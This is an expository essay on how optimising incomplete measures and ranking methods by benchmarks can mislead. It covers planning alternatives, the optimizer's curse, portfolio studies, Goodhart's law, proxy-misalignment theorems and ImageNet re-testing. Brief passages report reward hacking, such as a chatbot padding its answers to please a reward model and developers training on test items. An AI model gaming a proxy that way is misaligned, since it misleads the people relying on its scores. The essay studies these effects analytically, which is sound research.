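Brill argues more generally that a plan that loses on every modelled objective can still win on an omitted one. If the omitted objective matters enough, that plan is the best overall, but no weighting of the modelled objectives will rank it first. Publishing several scores on a leaderboard instead of one is therefore only a partial fix.

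Brill wrote only that omissions "may imply" that the best plan is an inferior one. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, went further and called a model's optimum unlikely to be the best solution to a complex planning problem. Whether they are right depends on what the model omits. If 20 of 1,000 possible plans escape being inferior, and the omitted objective is important and unrelated to the others, the best plan probably lies among the remaining 980. If the omitted objective is minor, or tends to improve along with the modelled ones, the best plan is probably still one of the 20 or close to one. (Later theorems on omitted attributes make such conditions exact.)

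### Plans that cost almost the same but differ

Brill did not want planners to give up their models. He wanted them to use a model to produce several good plans that were very different from each other, so that people could judge the plans on whatever the model left out. His method has the name "hop, skip and jump", and *Energy Scenario Exploration with Modeling to Generate Alternatives (MGA)* (2019) lists its steps:

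1. Find the optimal plan.
2. Decide how much worse than the optimum a plan may be, for instance 10% more expensive.
3. Make that limit a constraint.
4. Look for the plan that makes the least use of whatever the earlier plans used.
5. Repeat until the new plans stop changing much.

In the town's case, the optimum puts all 10 million litres at the riverside for $1,000,000, so the cost limit is $1,100,000. The engineers then minimise capacity at the riverside, with cost as a tie-breaker, and get the quarry plan at $1,040,000. Next they minimise capacity at the riverside and the quarry together and get the airport plan at $1,090,000. The council now has three clearly different plans to choose from. If the engineers had just asked for the next-cheapest plan, it would have moved a few litres to the quarry and left the same 600 homes with the smell.

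Chang and colleagues tried the method on a hypothetical region with 15 sources of wastewater and 12 possible sites for treatment plants. The cheapest plan had six plants and cost $1,917,000 a year. When the cost limit was set 10% higher, the computer found a plan with nine plants for $2,076,000 and one with eleven for $2,108,000. The nine-plant plan used none of the connecting sewers in the cheapest plan, so a region could have a quite different system for about 8% more money. Because the region was hypothetical, the example can't show that a real council would have preferred one of the more expensive plans.

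A plan that costs slightly more than the optimum in a model may not cost more in practice. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness of Mixed Integer DC Optimal Power* (2025), a paper on electricity grids, points out that many plans can differ from the optimum by much less than the model's uncertainty. Choosing the optimum among such plans means choosing on the basis of the model's error.

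The method can produce plans that differ only in ways nobody cares about. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) addresses this with stakeholder interviews, followed by a search for plans that differ on what the stakeholders mention. The method may also need a very large number of alternatives. *What is redundant and what is not?* (2022) reports that in large models of energy systems, even about 200 may be too few to establish that a particular design is impossible at near-optimal cost.

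### The optimizer's curse

Even a model that includes everything people care about relies on estimates, which are sometimes wrong. James Smith and Robert Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the option with the highest estimate turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose a hospital tries out three programs, each of which is really right 80% of the time. Each trial is equally likely to come out five points too high or five points too low. For any one program, the errors cancel out on average. But the hospital picks the program with the best result, and in seven cases out of eight at least one program gets a lucky trial. The winner's average result is therefore

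⅞ × 85 + ⅛ × 75 = 83.75

although the winner is no better than the others. With ten such programs the figure is almost 85. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, the average overstatement is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

The general proof is short. Let μᵢ be the true value of option *i* and Vᵢ the estimate of it. Let *c* be the option with the highest estimate and *b* the one that is truly best. Then V_c ≥ V_b, because *c* has the highest estimate, and μ_c ≤ μ_b, because *b* is best. Subtracting gives

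V_c − μ_c ≥ V_b − μ_b

The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for *b*. The choice of *b* doesn't depend on the estimates, so that error averages zero. The left-hand side, the overstatement for the chosen option, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever the errors could lead to the wrong choice.

If the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though the hospital should expect it to perform worse than its estimate. The ranking becomes less reliable when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, the hospital may already have a program that years of use have shown to be right 82% of the time. The new winner will usually score 85% in its trial, so a hospital that compares the two numbers will replace a program that is right 82% of the time with one that is right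 80% of the time.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and to pull the noisy ones further:

adjusted value = *m* + *w*(V − *m*), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *m* is the average for options of this kind, *s* is the standard deviation of their true values, and *e* is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. If *m* = 80 and *s* = 4, a program that scored 90 in a small trial with *e* = 8 has *w* = 0.2 and an adjusted value of 82. A second program that scored 87 in a large trial with *e* = 2 has *w* = 0.8 and an adjusted value of 85.6, so it is the better choice despite its lower score. The adjustment requires sensible values of *m* and *s*, which a buyer may have to guess.

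### Equal shares against 14 models

Investment offers an unusually good test of whether such errors matter, because anyone can look up what a portfolio would have earned. The standard theory, which Harry Markowitz published in 1952, chooses the share *xᵢ* of money in each asset so as to maximise

Σ *xᵢ*μᵢ − (γ/2) Σ *xᵢxⱼ*σᵢⱼ

where μᵢ is an asset's expected return, σᵢⱼ measures how far two assets rise and fall together, and γ is the investor's dislike of risk. An investor who knew the true μ and σ could not do better by this standard. In practice she estimates them from past prices, and for 25 assets she needs 350 separate estimates.

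In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 such models with the rule of putting an equal share of the money into every asset, which needs no estimates. On seven sets of monthly returns, they fitted each model to a window of months, typically ten years, and recorded what its portfolio earned in the following month. They then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. They judged the results by turnover, the riskless return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio's uncertain return, and the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its standard deviation.

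None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares. In the data on American industry sectors, the standard optimised portfolio had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38 when the researchers fitted and judged it on the same data, against 0.19 for equal shares. On months outside the data used to fit it, its ratio fell to 0.08. This reversal in ranking is stronger evidence than a lower score alone. The optimiser had put the most money into assets whose past returns happened to make them look better than they were, much as the hospital picked the program with the lucky trial. From simulations based on the American stock market, the three economists estimated that the standard model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

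Later researchers disputed how far this result counts against optimisation. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that five or ten years of returns often give absurd forecasts, such as a negative expected return on shares. With longer records, or even rough but plausible assumptions, their optimised portfolios usually beat an equal split. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) found that the original study's design had pushed the standard model into extremely aggressive portfolios, and that simple rules based on how much each asset fluctuates could beat an equal split even after trading costs. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) found that combining an equal split with optimised portfolios generally did better than either alone.

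These replies make a persuasive case for optimisation in general, but the original warning still holds. An investor who followed the textbook model with ten years of data would often have done worse than one who divided her money equally. Several of the 14 models included corrections for estimation error, but these didn't reliably make them better than equal division.

### No free lunch

Some writers reach for a more sweeping argument, that mathematicians have proved no method of optimisation is better than any other. The source is *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) by David Wolpert and William Macready. They considered algorithms that search a finite set of options by trying them one at a time, without repeats. For any two such algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of tries *m* and any sequence of results *d*, they proved that

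Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*)

where the sum runs over every possible problem *f*, meaning every way of assigning scores to the options. Averaged over all of these problems, the two algorithms do equally well, however one measures success from the results they find.

Suppose a machine has a low, a middle and a high setting, and each either works or fails, so there are eight possible patterns. An engineer who can test two settings will find a working one in six of the eight patterns, whichever two she tests and in whatever order. If all eight patterns are equally likely, every strategy for choosing the two settings has the same chance of finding one that works.

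But suppose she knows that if a setting works, every higher one works too. Then only four patterns are possible: none work, only the high one works, the top two work, or all work. If she tests the high setting first, she finds a working one in three of the four patterns. If she tests the low and middle settings, she finds one in only two, so knowing how the settings are related makes testing the high one first the better strategy.

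Real problems usually have structure like this, since similar designs tend to perform similarly. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that the equality holds over a set of equally likely problems exactly when the set contains every reshuffling of each problem in it. The engineer's four patterns fail that condition, because the set includes "only the high one works" but not "only the low one works". The theorems therefore rule out a method that is superior on all conceivable problems, but they allow one that is best on every problem engineers actually have. They also leave open whether the method that performs best on a benchmark will perform best in a factory.

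### Benchmarks for optimisers

Whether the best method on a benchmark is also the best in practice depends on how closely the benchmark's problems resemble those met in practice. In *Benchmarking that Matters*, Kononova, van Stein and colleagues (2025) argue that the resemblance is poor for "black-box" optimisers, a large group of methods that improve a design by trying out versions of it, for example in a crash simulation, without a formula for how the result depends on the design.

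Academics built BBOB, the best-known test suite for optimization algorithms, to find out why an algorithm succeeds or fails. One of its test functions is shaped like a round bowl and another like a very stretched one. An algorithm's results on the two are informative mainly when compared, because the difference shows how much the stretching hurts it. The stretching is deliberately extreme, whether or not such problems occur in practice. An algorithm with the best average over the whole suite has therefore won on a mixture of problems that nobody chose to represent industry.

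A company usually wants one reliable algorithm for one expensive problem and has little time to experiment. Kononova and colleagues cite a poll in which practitioners submitted 45 real problems. For about 80% of them, many important features were unknown, such as whether small changes in a design could make the result jump. For 20%, no known design met all the requirements. Many of the problems allowed fewer than 1,000 trials. Only 15 of the 63 entries in a recent catalogue of test problems and suites came from real applications.

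The paper proposes a shared database of realistic problems, each described by features that an engineer can state without running anything. A company would find the closest match to its own problem and use the algorithm that did best there. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether problems with similar features produce similar rankings. It gives good reasons to distrust BBOB's overall winner as a guide for industry, but it doesn't measure how often that winner is the wrong choice.

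### The case for better models

Optimisers answer all of this much as utility theorists do. They say that a model that omits the smell should include it, and that a model with uncertain numbers should include the uncertainty. *Perspectives on MS Applications* gives an early version of this answer. It defines true optimisation as taking account of every relevant factor that people can identify, and warns against optimisation for its own sake.

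Robust optimisation is the most developed form of this answer. Instead of one figure for each uncertain quantity, the modeller specifies a set *U* of values it might take, and then looks for the plan *x* whose worst case is least bad:

minimise over *x* the largest value of cost(*x*, *u*) for *u* in *U*

If flooding could raise the cost of the riverside works from $1,000,000 to $1,150,000, while the quarry could cost at most $1,070,000, a robust model selects the quarry even if smell is left out of the model.

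Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski tested the idea in 2000 on 90 problems from NETLIB, a standard benchmark collection for linear programming. In 13 of them, changing uncertain numbers by 0.01% could make the supposedly optimal plan break a constraint by more than 50%. A factory that followed such a plan might have only half the material it needed. The robust plans avoided this, and their objective values were almost as good. For errors of this kind, better optimisation is the right response, and satisficing or equal shares would discard useful information.

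The modeller must still choose *U*. If it is too small, the plan looks safer than it is, and if it is too large, the plan costs more because it guards against disasters that will never happen. Robust optimisation also protects only against errors in quantities already in the model. The town's engineers could get every cost range right and still leave out the smell, unless they asked the people who live by the river or showed them more than one plan.

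## Formal results on optimising an incomplete measure

The town's engineers left out the smell because they had not asked the neighbours. In other cases, people know what their measure omits but use it anyway because they cannot measure the rest. Economists and computer scientists have proved several results about what happens when someone optimises such a measure.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

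In the early 1970s, central bankers used past statistical relationships to choose targets for the money supply. Charles Goodhart noticed that the relationships broke down most severely for the targets the bankers had chosen. In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), he says this led him to remark, as a throwaway joke at a 1975 conference in Sydney, that such a relationship "will tend to collapse" once officials rely on it to control something.

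Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities that depend on the institutions of the time, not coincidences in the data. For example, short waiting times may accompany good care in a country's hospitals, but only while nobody's pay depends on shortening them.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and applies it to AI benchmarks, whose scores are less informative to a buyer once developers have trained on the test items or reported only their better results. Strathern's wording is stronger than Goodhart's, since he described only a tendency.

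The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics. The more people use a number to make decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). In one of his examples, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught pupils the answers to the test. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable under ordinary teaching. His law adds to Goodhart's the claim that relying on a measure can also harm the process being measured, as it harmed the teaching in Texarkana.

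### Four mechanisms

Neither law explains how the damage comes about. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional mechanism is the optimizer's curse applied to proxies. Anyone who selects for high scores also selects for errors that inflate them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone and gets tall players who are mostly less good than their height suggests.

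The harm from optimising an incomplete measure depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that errors that follow a bell curve have only a weak effect, while errors that are occasionally enormous can make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 programs have true accuracies between 60% and 70%. Ten have seen the test answers and score 20 points too high, while the rest score within a point of their true accuracy. Those ten will take the top ten places, and if the leak was unrelated to quality, choosing the top-scoring program will be no better than choosing one at random.

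In the extremal mechanism, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read accurately in a breeze but far too low in a hurricane, so its readings no longer predict the damage.

The causal mechanism appears when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, such as a teacher who raises her pupils' marks without improving their work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a subtler example. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are both longer and better, but a chatbot that learns to write longer answers will not become more informative as a result.

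The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras.

These mechanisms give reasons to check a proxy, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, they do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful or that stronger optimisation always worsens performance on the goal. Determining when it does requires a model with explicit assumptions.

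### Rewarding the measured task

In the 1980s, American teachers and politicians argued over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a model in which paying by test scores can cause this neglect.

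In a simple version, a teacher spends *t*₁ hours a week on tested skills and *t*₂ hours on untested ones. The school cannot observe her hours. It sees only a test result *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is random error, and pays her

wage = *F* + α*x*

where *F* is a fixed sum and α is the bonus for each point. She enjoys her work up to a limit of, say, 40 hours and finds any further hours increasingly unpleasant. She has no preference between the two kinds of teaching.

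With no bonus, she works 40 hours and is happy to divide them as the school asks. Any bonus pays her only for hours spent on tested skills, so she spends all her time on those. If the pupils' benefit is *t*₁ × *t*₂, an even split of the 40 hours gives 20 × 20 = 400. If a bonus leads her to work 45 hours, the benefit is 45 × 0 = 0. The best bonus is therefore zero, however precise the test is.

The product formula is an extreme assumption, because it makes the tested skills worthless without the untested ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the result for builders who renovate homes. They similarly assume that a job has no value if the builder ignores qualities such as care over details. They use the result to explain why homeowners seldom offer a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify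 and check quality more easily.

When the two tasks are not perfect substitutes, some bonus may be worthwhile. If the worker does not mind risk and still does some of the unmeasured task, the best rate is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra hour of measured work displaces. Suppose an hour of teaching tested skills is worth $10 to a school, an hour of teaching untested skills is worth $12, and each extra hour on tested skills displaces half an hour on untested ones. The bonus should be $10 − ½ × $12 = $4. If each extra hour displaces 50 minutes instead, the bonus should be zero. But if preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should be more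 than $10.

Some evidence from business fits the model. A fast-food franchisee, who owns the restaurant and bears the loss if it runs down, keeps at least 90% of sales revenue after paying royalties. The manager of an almost identical restaurant owned by the chain typically gets no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The chain has good reason not to offer one if it would lead managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure.

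Developers are in the teacher's position if their funding or promotion depends on their benchmark rank. Of two equally able teams, the one that ignores reliability and ease of use will probably score higher on accuracy. The less useful program can then rank higher, as well as both programs looking better than they are. How likely this is depends on the ratio in the formula. Some work on accuracy also makes a program more reliable, in which case a contest that rewards accuracy would improve both accuracy and reliability.

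### A proxy that omits some attributes

A teacher on a fixed wage will do some unmeasured work because she likes it, but an optimisation program has no such tendency, so only luck or a constraint protects anything its objective omits. Brill warned planners about omitted objectives in 1979, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which such omissions are certain to do harm.

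In their model, people care about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* rises with each one. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The designer gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

One of the paper's examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about four attributes, but their proxy includes only advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Utility is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The numbers below show one possible path, assuming no attribute can fall below zero.

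| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Quality of engagement | 1 | 5 | 7.07 |
| Diversity of content | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being of the community | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Proxy (first two) | 2 | 10 | 14.14 |
| Utility (all four) | 16 | 20 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls below 16. If a benchmark ranked such systems by the proxy, a powerful optimiser that reached the end would rank above a weaker one that stopped halfway, although the weaker one would serve people better.

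Diversity and well-being end at their minimum for a simple reason. As long as either is above it, the machine can take a little away, use the freed resources for revenue or engagement, and raise the proxy. In the example the damage stops at 14.14 because the attributes stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold:

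1. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
2. For every level of utility, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

The compactness condition is plausible where returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of an attribute benefits people less relative to the resources it takes. If the condition fails, a machine can fully optimise some proxy while utility keeps returning to at least a fixed level.

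Changing the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. If a law kept diversity and well-being at 4 or above, full optimisation of the same proxy would raise utility from 16 to 19.66. If the machine had to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain in the proxy would be an equal gain in utility. That rule is safe, but on this website it would allow no improvement, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units of resources.

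People can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps are sure to help if the machine wastes no resources and the proxy consists of whatever people currently care about most, relative to the resources it uses. At the start, those attributes are revenue and engagement. By the halfway point, all four attributes matter equally, so the optimisation should stop. But this method requires someone to know how much well-being matters at each step, and the designers left well-being out because it was so hard to measure.

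Limiting the optimiser's power can also help. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that optimising some proxies improves on the present situation if the machine's capabilities are weak enough, even though a sufficiently capable machine would cause a disaster by optimising the same proxies. It calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

Incomplete proxies are common in image generation, where developers tune programs for qualities such as beauty, realism and a good match to the user's request. Yan and Cheng (2026) note in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* that developers usually combine scores for these qualities using fixed weights, though what matters most varies from picture to picture. Researchers then often judge the results by automated measures similar to the ones they optimised, so both sets of scores can rise without showing whether users like the pictures more.

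### From possible to common

The theorem on omitted attributes covers only proxies that ignore at least one attribute completely. Neth objects to this limit and thinks proxies that include every attribute in a simplified form are equally worth studying, as reported in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026). Cross and colleagues study several kinds of proxy, including ones that are right about almost everything.

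In their simplest example, two trains approach a junction and a program sets two switches. People value the four possible outcomes at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a value of 1, and a program that optimised it would crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, a proxy with a single wrong value can be this disastrous.

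They also show that people who are easier to please are safer, because a proxy must be wrong about more outcomes to guarantee the worst result. For example, if people rated 20 out of 100 outcomes as perfect and did not put all the rest in one class, the proxy would have to be wrong about at least 21.

These results prove that a harmful proxy exists, but not how often one would occur in practice. Suppose the railway proxy is wrong about one outcome chosen at random and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The program then causes a crash only if the error falls on the crash and the value exceeds 0.9, which happens one time in 40. It chooses something other than the best outcome one time in four. The risk of a crash would be higher if engineers tended to overlook crashes in particular, and lower if they checked for crashes first.

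The same limit applies to the other models. They prove the weak claim that the top method can be the wrong one, and they identify circumstances in which a buyer should worry. They can't establish the strong claim that rankings barely help, because that depends on how many real benchmarks meet the models' conditions, which can only be found by examining the benchmarks.

### The most accurate adviser

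Accuracy is an incomplete measure for a program that gives advice, since a person decides whether to follow it. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021) find that the most accurate program does not necessarily produce the best results when a person works with it. They combine a formal model with tests on data, so their work gives some idea of how much better the results with a less accurate program might be.

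In their model, a program outputs a recommendation and a confidence level. The person either accepts the recommendation or ignores it and solves the case herself. A correct decision adds 1 to the score, a mistake subtracts β, and the effort of solving the case subtracts λ.

| | Decision is correct | Decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the advice | 1 | −β |
| Solves the case herself | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

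Let *p* be the program's confidence, which she takes to be the chance that it is right, and let *a* be the chance that she is right on her own. Accepting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average, and solving is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. She should accept if

*p* − (1 − *p*)β ≥ *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ

Adding β to both sides gives (1 + β)*p* ≥ (1 + β)*a* − λ, and dividing by 1 + β gives the rule:

*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β)

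Suppose she is always right when she solves a case (*a* = 1), the effort takes half a point off her score (λ = 0.5), and a mistake takes off one point (β = 1). The threshold is then 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, so she accepts advice when the program's confidence is at least 75%.

Below the threshold, the program's accuracy makes no difference to her, because she ignores its answer. Imagine two programs that each advise her on 100 cases:

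| | Program X | Program Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with 95% confidence | 40 (38 right) | 60 (57 right) |
| Cases with lower confidence | 60 (42 right) | 40 (20 right) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 77% |
| Points from accepted advice | 38 − 2 = 36 | 57 − 3 = 54 |
| Points from cases she solves | 60 × 0.5 = 30 | 40 × 0.5 = 20 |
| Total | 66 | 74 |

X is more accurate than Y, but much of its advantage is on cases where she doesn't use its advice. Y helps her more because it leaves her fewer cases to solve herself.

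Bansal and colleagues looked for this effect in two artificial datasets and four real ones, which covered deaths in hospital, reoffending and two kinds of credit risk. They trained one version of each program for accuracy, as is usual, and another to maximise the team's expected utility. On the hospital data, training a linear model for team utility instead of accuracy lowered its accuracy from 0.881 to 0.877 and raised expected team utility from 0.694 to 0.760. This gain of 0.066 grew to 0.127 when the simulated person was right only 80% of the time, and disappeared when the penalty for a mistake was five points instead of one. No real people took part, and the simulated person always followed the rule and trusted the program's stated confidence.

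The researchers also added up the points that each team would actually have earned. This realised utility fell on all four real datasets, with both the linear model and a small neural network, so the team with the more accurate program earned more points in every case. On the hospital data, the linear model's realised utility dropped from 0.800 to 0.765.

Expected and realised utility can diverge because expected utility rises with the program's confidence. With β = 1, a correct accepted answer adds 0.6 to expected utility if the program was 80% confident and 0.98 if it was 99% confident, but the person earns one point either way. A program can therefore raise its expected utility by becoming more confident in answers it already had right, which doesn't benefit her.

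On one of the credit datasets, training for expected utility made the team worse off. The accurate linear model had an expected team utility of 0.487, slightly less than the 0.5 the person would get by solving every case herself. The training produced a program that was never confident, so she did solve every case and got 0.5. But the accurate model's realised utility had been 0.575. The training backfired because expected utility, which was supposed to be a better objective than accuracy, was also an incomplete measure.

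To check whether the training procedure caused the divergence, Bansal and colleagues reduced each real dataset to two features and searched exhaustively through linear models. The two kinds of utility still diverged. When they searched directly for the highest realised utility, the chosen model beat the one trained in the usual way by 0.005 on new hospital cases and 0.007 on the reoffending data. It did slightly worse on both credit datasets, which they attributed to overfitting.

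## Re-testing studies: whether the winner stays the winner

The easiest way to test a benchmark's ranking is to keep the methods and change the data, the metric or the people who judge the answers. Such a test cannot show how well a method works for its users. But if the top method loses its lead when tested on different photographs, a buyer has little reason to expect it to stay ahead in use.

### New photographs, same order

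By 2018, researchers had been testing programs on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years, so the latest programs might have become good at those photographs in particular. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a second test set of 10,000 images in the same way as the first. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period, and paid online workers to confirm the labels under the original instructions. They also built a new test set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes.

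Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The relation between old and new accuracy on ImageNet was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The programs ranked in almost the same order on the new images as on the old ones. AlexNet, the winner in 2012, came 64th on both sets. The original leader came third on the new images, and the program that had been fourth came first. But both got 72.2% of the new images right, with a margin of error of about one point, so someone who had picked the original leader lost almost no accuracy.

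The line had a slope of 1.11, so each point gained on the old set corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and better programs lost less accuracy. This suggests that the drop did not come from programs adapting to the old photographs. If it had, the most recent programs should have lost the most, because their makers had tuned them after years of published results. Recht and colleagues think the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images they had collected, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

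Other popular benchmarks have also held up. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) reviewed 107 survey papers and reported little or no harm from reusing test sets in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, or in more than 100 classification contests on the website Kaggle. Competition for the top place had not ruined these rankings, although a strong reading of Goodhart's law predicts that it would.

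A rebuilt ImageNet keeps the original categories, including 147 for dogs. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping its size, at 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. They chose unrelated nouns that ImageNet does not use. For each noun, a program picked images from a collection of 5 billion web pictures by comparing their captions with the noun's dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained six well-known network designs from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to one published in 2022, with the same tuning budget for each.

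The best design got about 50% right, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but all six ranked in the same order on both tests. Each design's improvement over AlexNet was also similar in size on both. Two unrelated orderings of six would match only once in 720 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the six designs represent successive advances over a decade, so the result is only weak evidence that the ranking of two programs released in the same month would also hold.

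Noisy labels can lower programs' scores without changing their ranking. For example, if someone replaces 40% of the labels in a large test with random ones, a program that used to get 90% right will now match about 54% of the labels, and one that used to get 80% right will match about 48%.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that rankings, not scores, are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He finds the stability of these rankings surprising because researchers put test data on the internet, although statisticians had advised locking it away.

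Hardt limits this conclusion to benchmarks like ImageNet. Language models train on much of the internet, so a worse model may score higher because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same practice material before testing it. Language benchmarks also combine many tasks into one ranking, so the order of two leading models can depend on which other models are ranked.

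Suppose a leaderboard ranks programs by their average place on three tasks. X beats Y on the first two and loses to Y on the third, so X leads with an average place of 1.33 to Y's 1.67. Then two weak programs enter, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the third. X's places become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while Y's average is still 1.67, so Y now leads even though neither program has changed.

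### Different tasks, different winners

The choice of tasks matters too. SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, averages the results of eight tasks. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) re-ranked some 55 models using different subsets of those tasks. The 70 possible sets of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top-three lists.

This is good evidence for the weak claim that the leader is sometimes the wrong choice. It is less damaging to benchmarks than it sounds, because many of the 55 models were variants of one design, and similar models easily change rank. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) likewise describes unstable rankings as a problem of comparing many models at once. Dehghani and colleagues also counted how often the winner changed, but didn't measure how many points a person would lose by choosing the wrong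 model.

They measured agreement further down the ranking with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For 32 models on 19 visual tasks, the average τ between the ranking on a single task and the overall ranking was about 0.60, which means the two rankings agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. For seven methods playing 46 Atari games, τ was about 0.49, or agreement on roughly 75% of pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so an overall ranking does help to predict which of two methods will do better on a given task. However, τ was negative for a few of the visual tasks, which means that the model with the lower overall rank did better in more than half of the pairs on those tasks.

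Rankings that agree well on average can still disagree badly in a particular case. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested whether a small selection of tasks ranks agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, in the same order as a full benchmark. Random selections usually gave a similar ranking, but in the worst case, on the SciCode benchmark, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.19. For selections of medium-difficulty tasks, the correlation never fell below 0.56. Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot separate them, so a selection full of such tasks ranks agents by chance. *SELECTOR* (2022) reported a similar problem for optimisation algorithms, where statistical comparisons on BBOB and four other test suites did not give consistent results from one suite to another.

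### Photographs from clinics and farms

ImageNot still consisted of pictures from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) used images that people had collected to solve practical problems. They further trained 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six such datasets, tuning each model extensively. The results below are for the models above 70% on ImageNet, with every metric on a scale of 0 to 100.

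| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per extra point on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.05 | 0.00 |

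When all the older models were included, models that did better on ImageNet generally did better here as well. Among models with ImageNet accuracy above 70%, the relation almost disappeared. A clinic that moved to a model ten points higher on ImageNet could expect a gain of about 0.1 points in grading eye disease.

The satellite task was probably too easy to show a difference, since most models scored above 99%. The eye disease task was harder and left room for improvement. The winner of a public contest on that dataset scored 0.936, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades. Fang and colleagues raised a mid-sized model's score to 0.896 by using larger images, extra data and altered copies of the training pictures. The same changes brought a larger model from the same family, which was better on ImageNet, to only 0.890.

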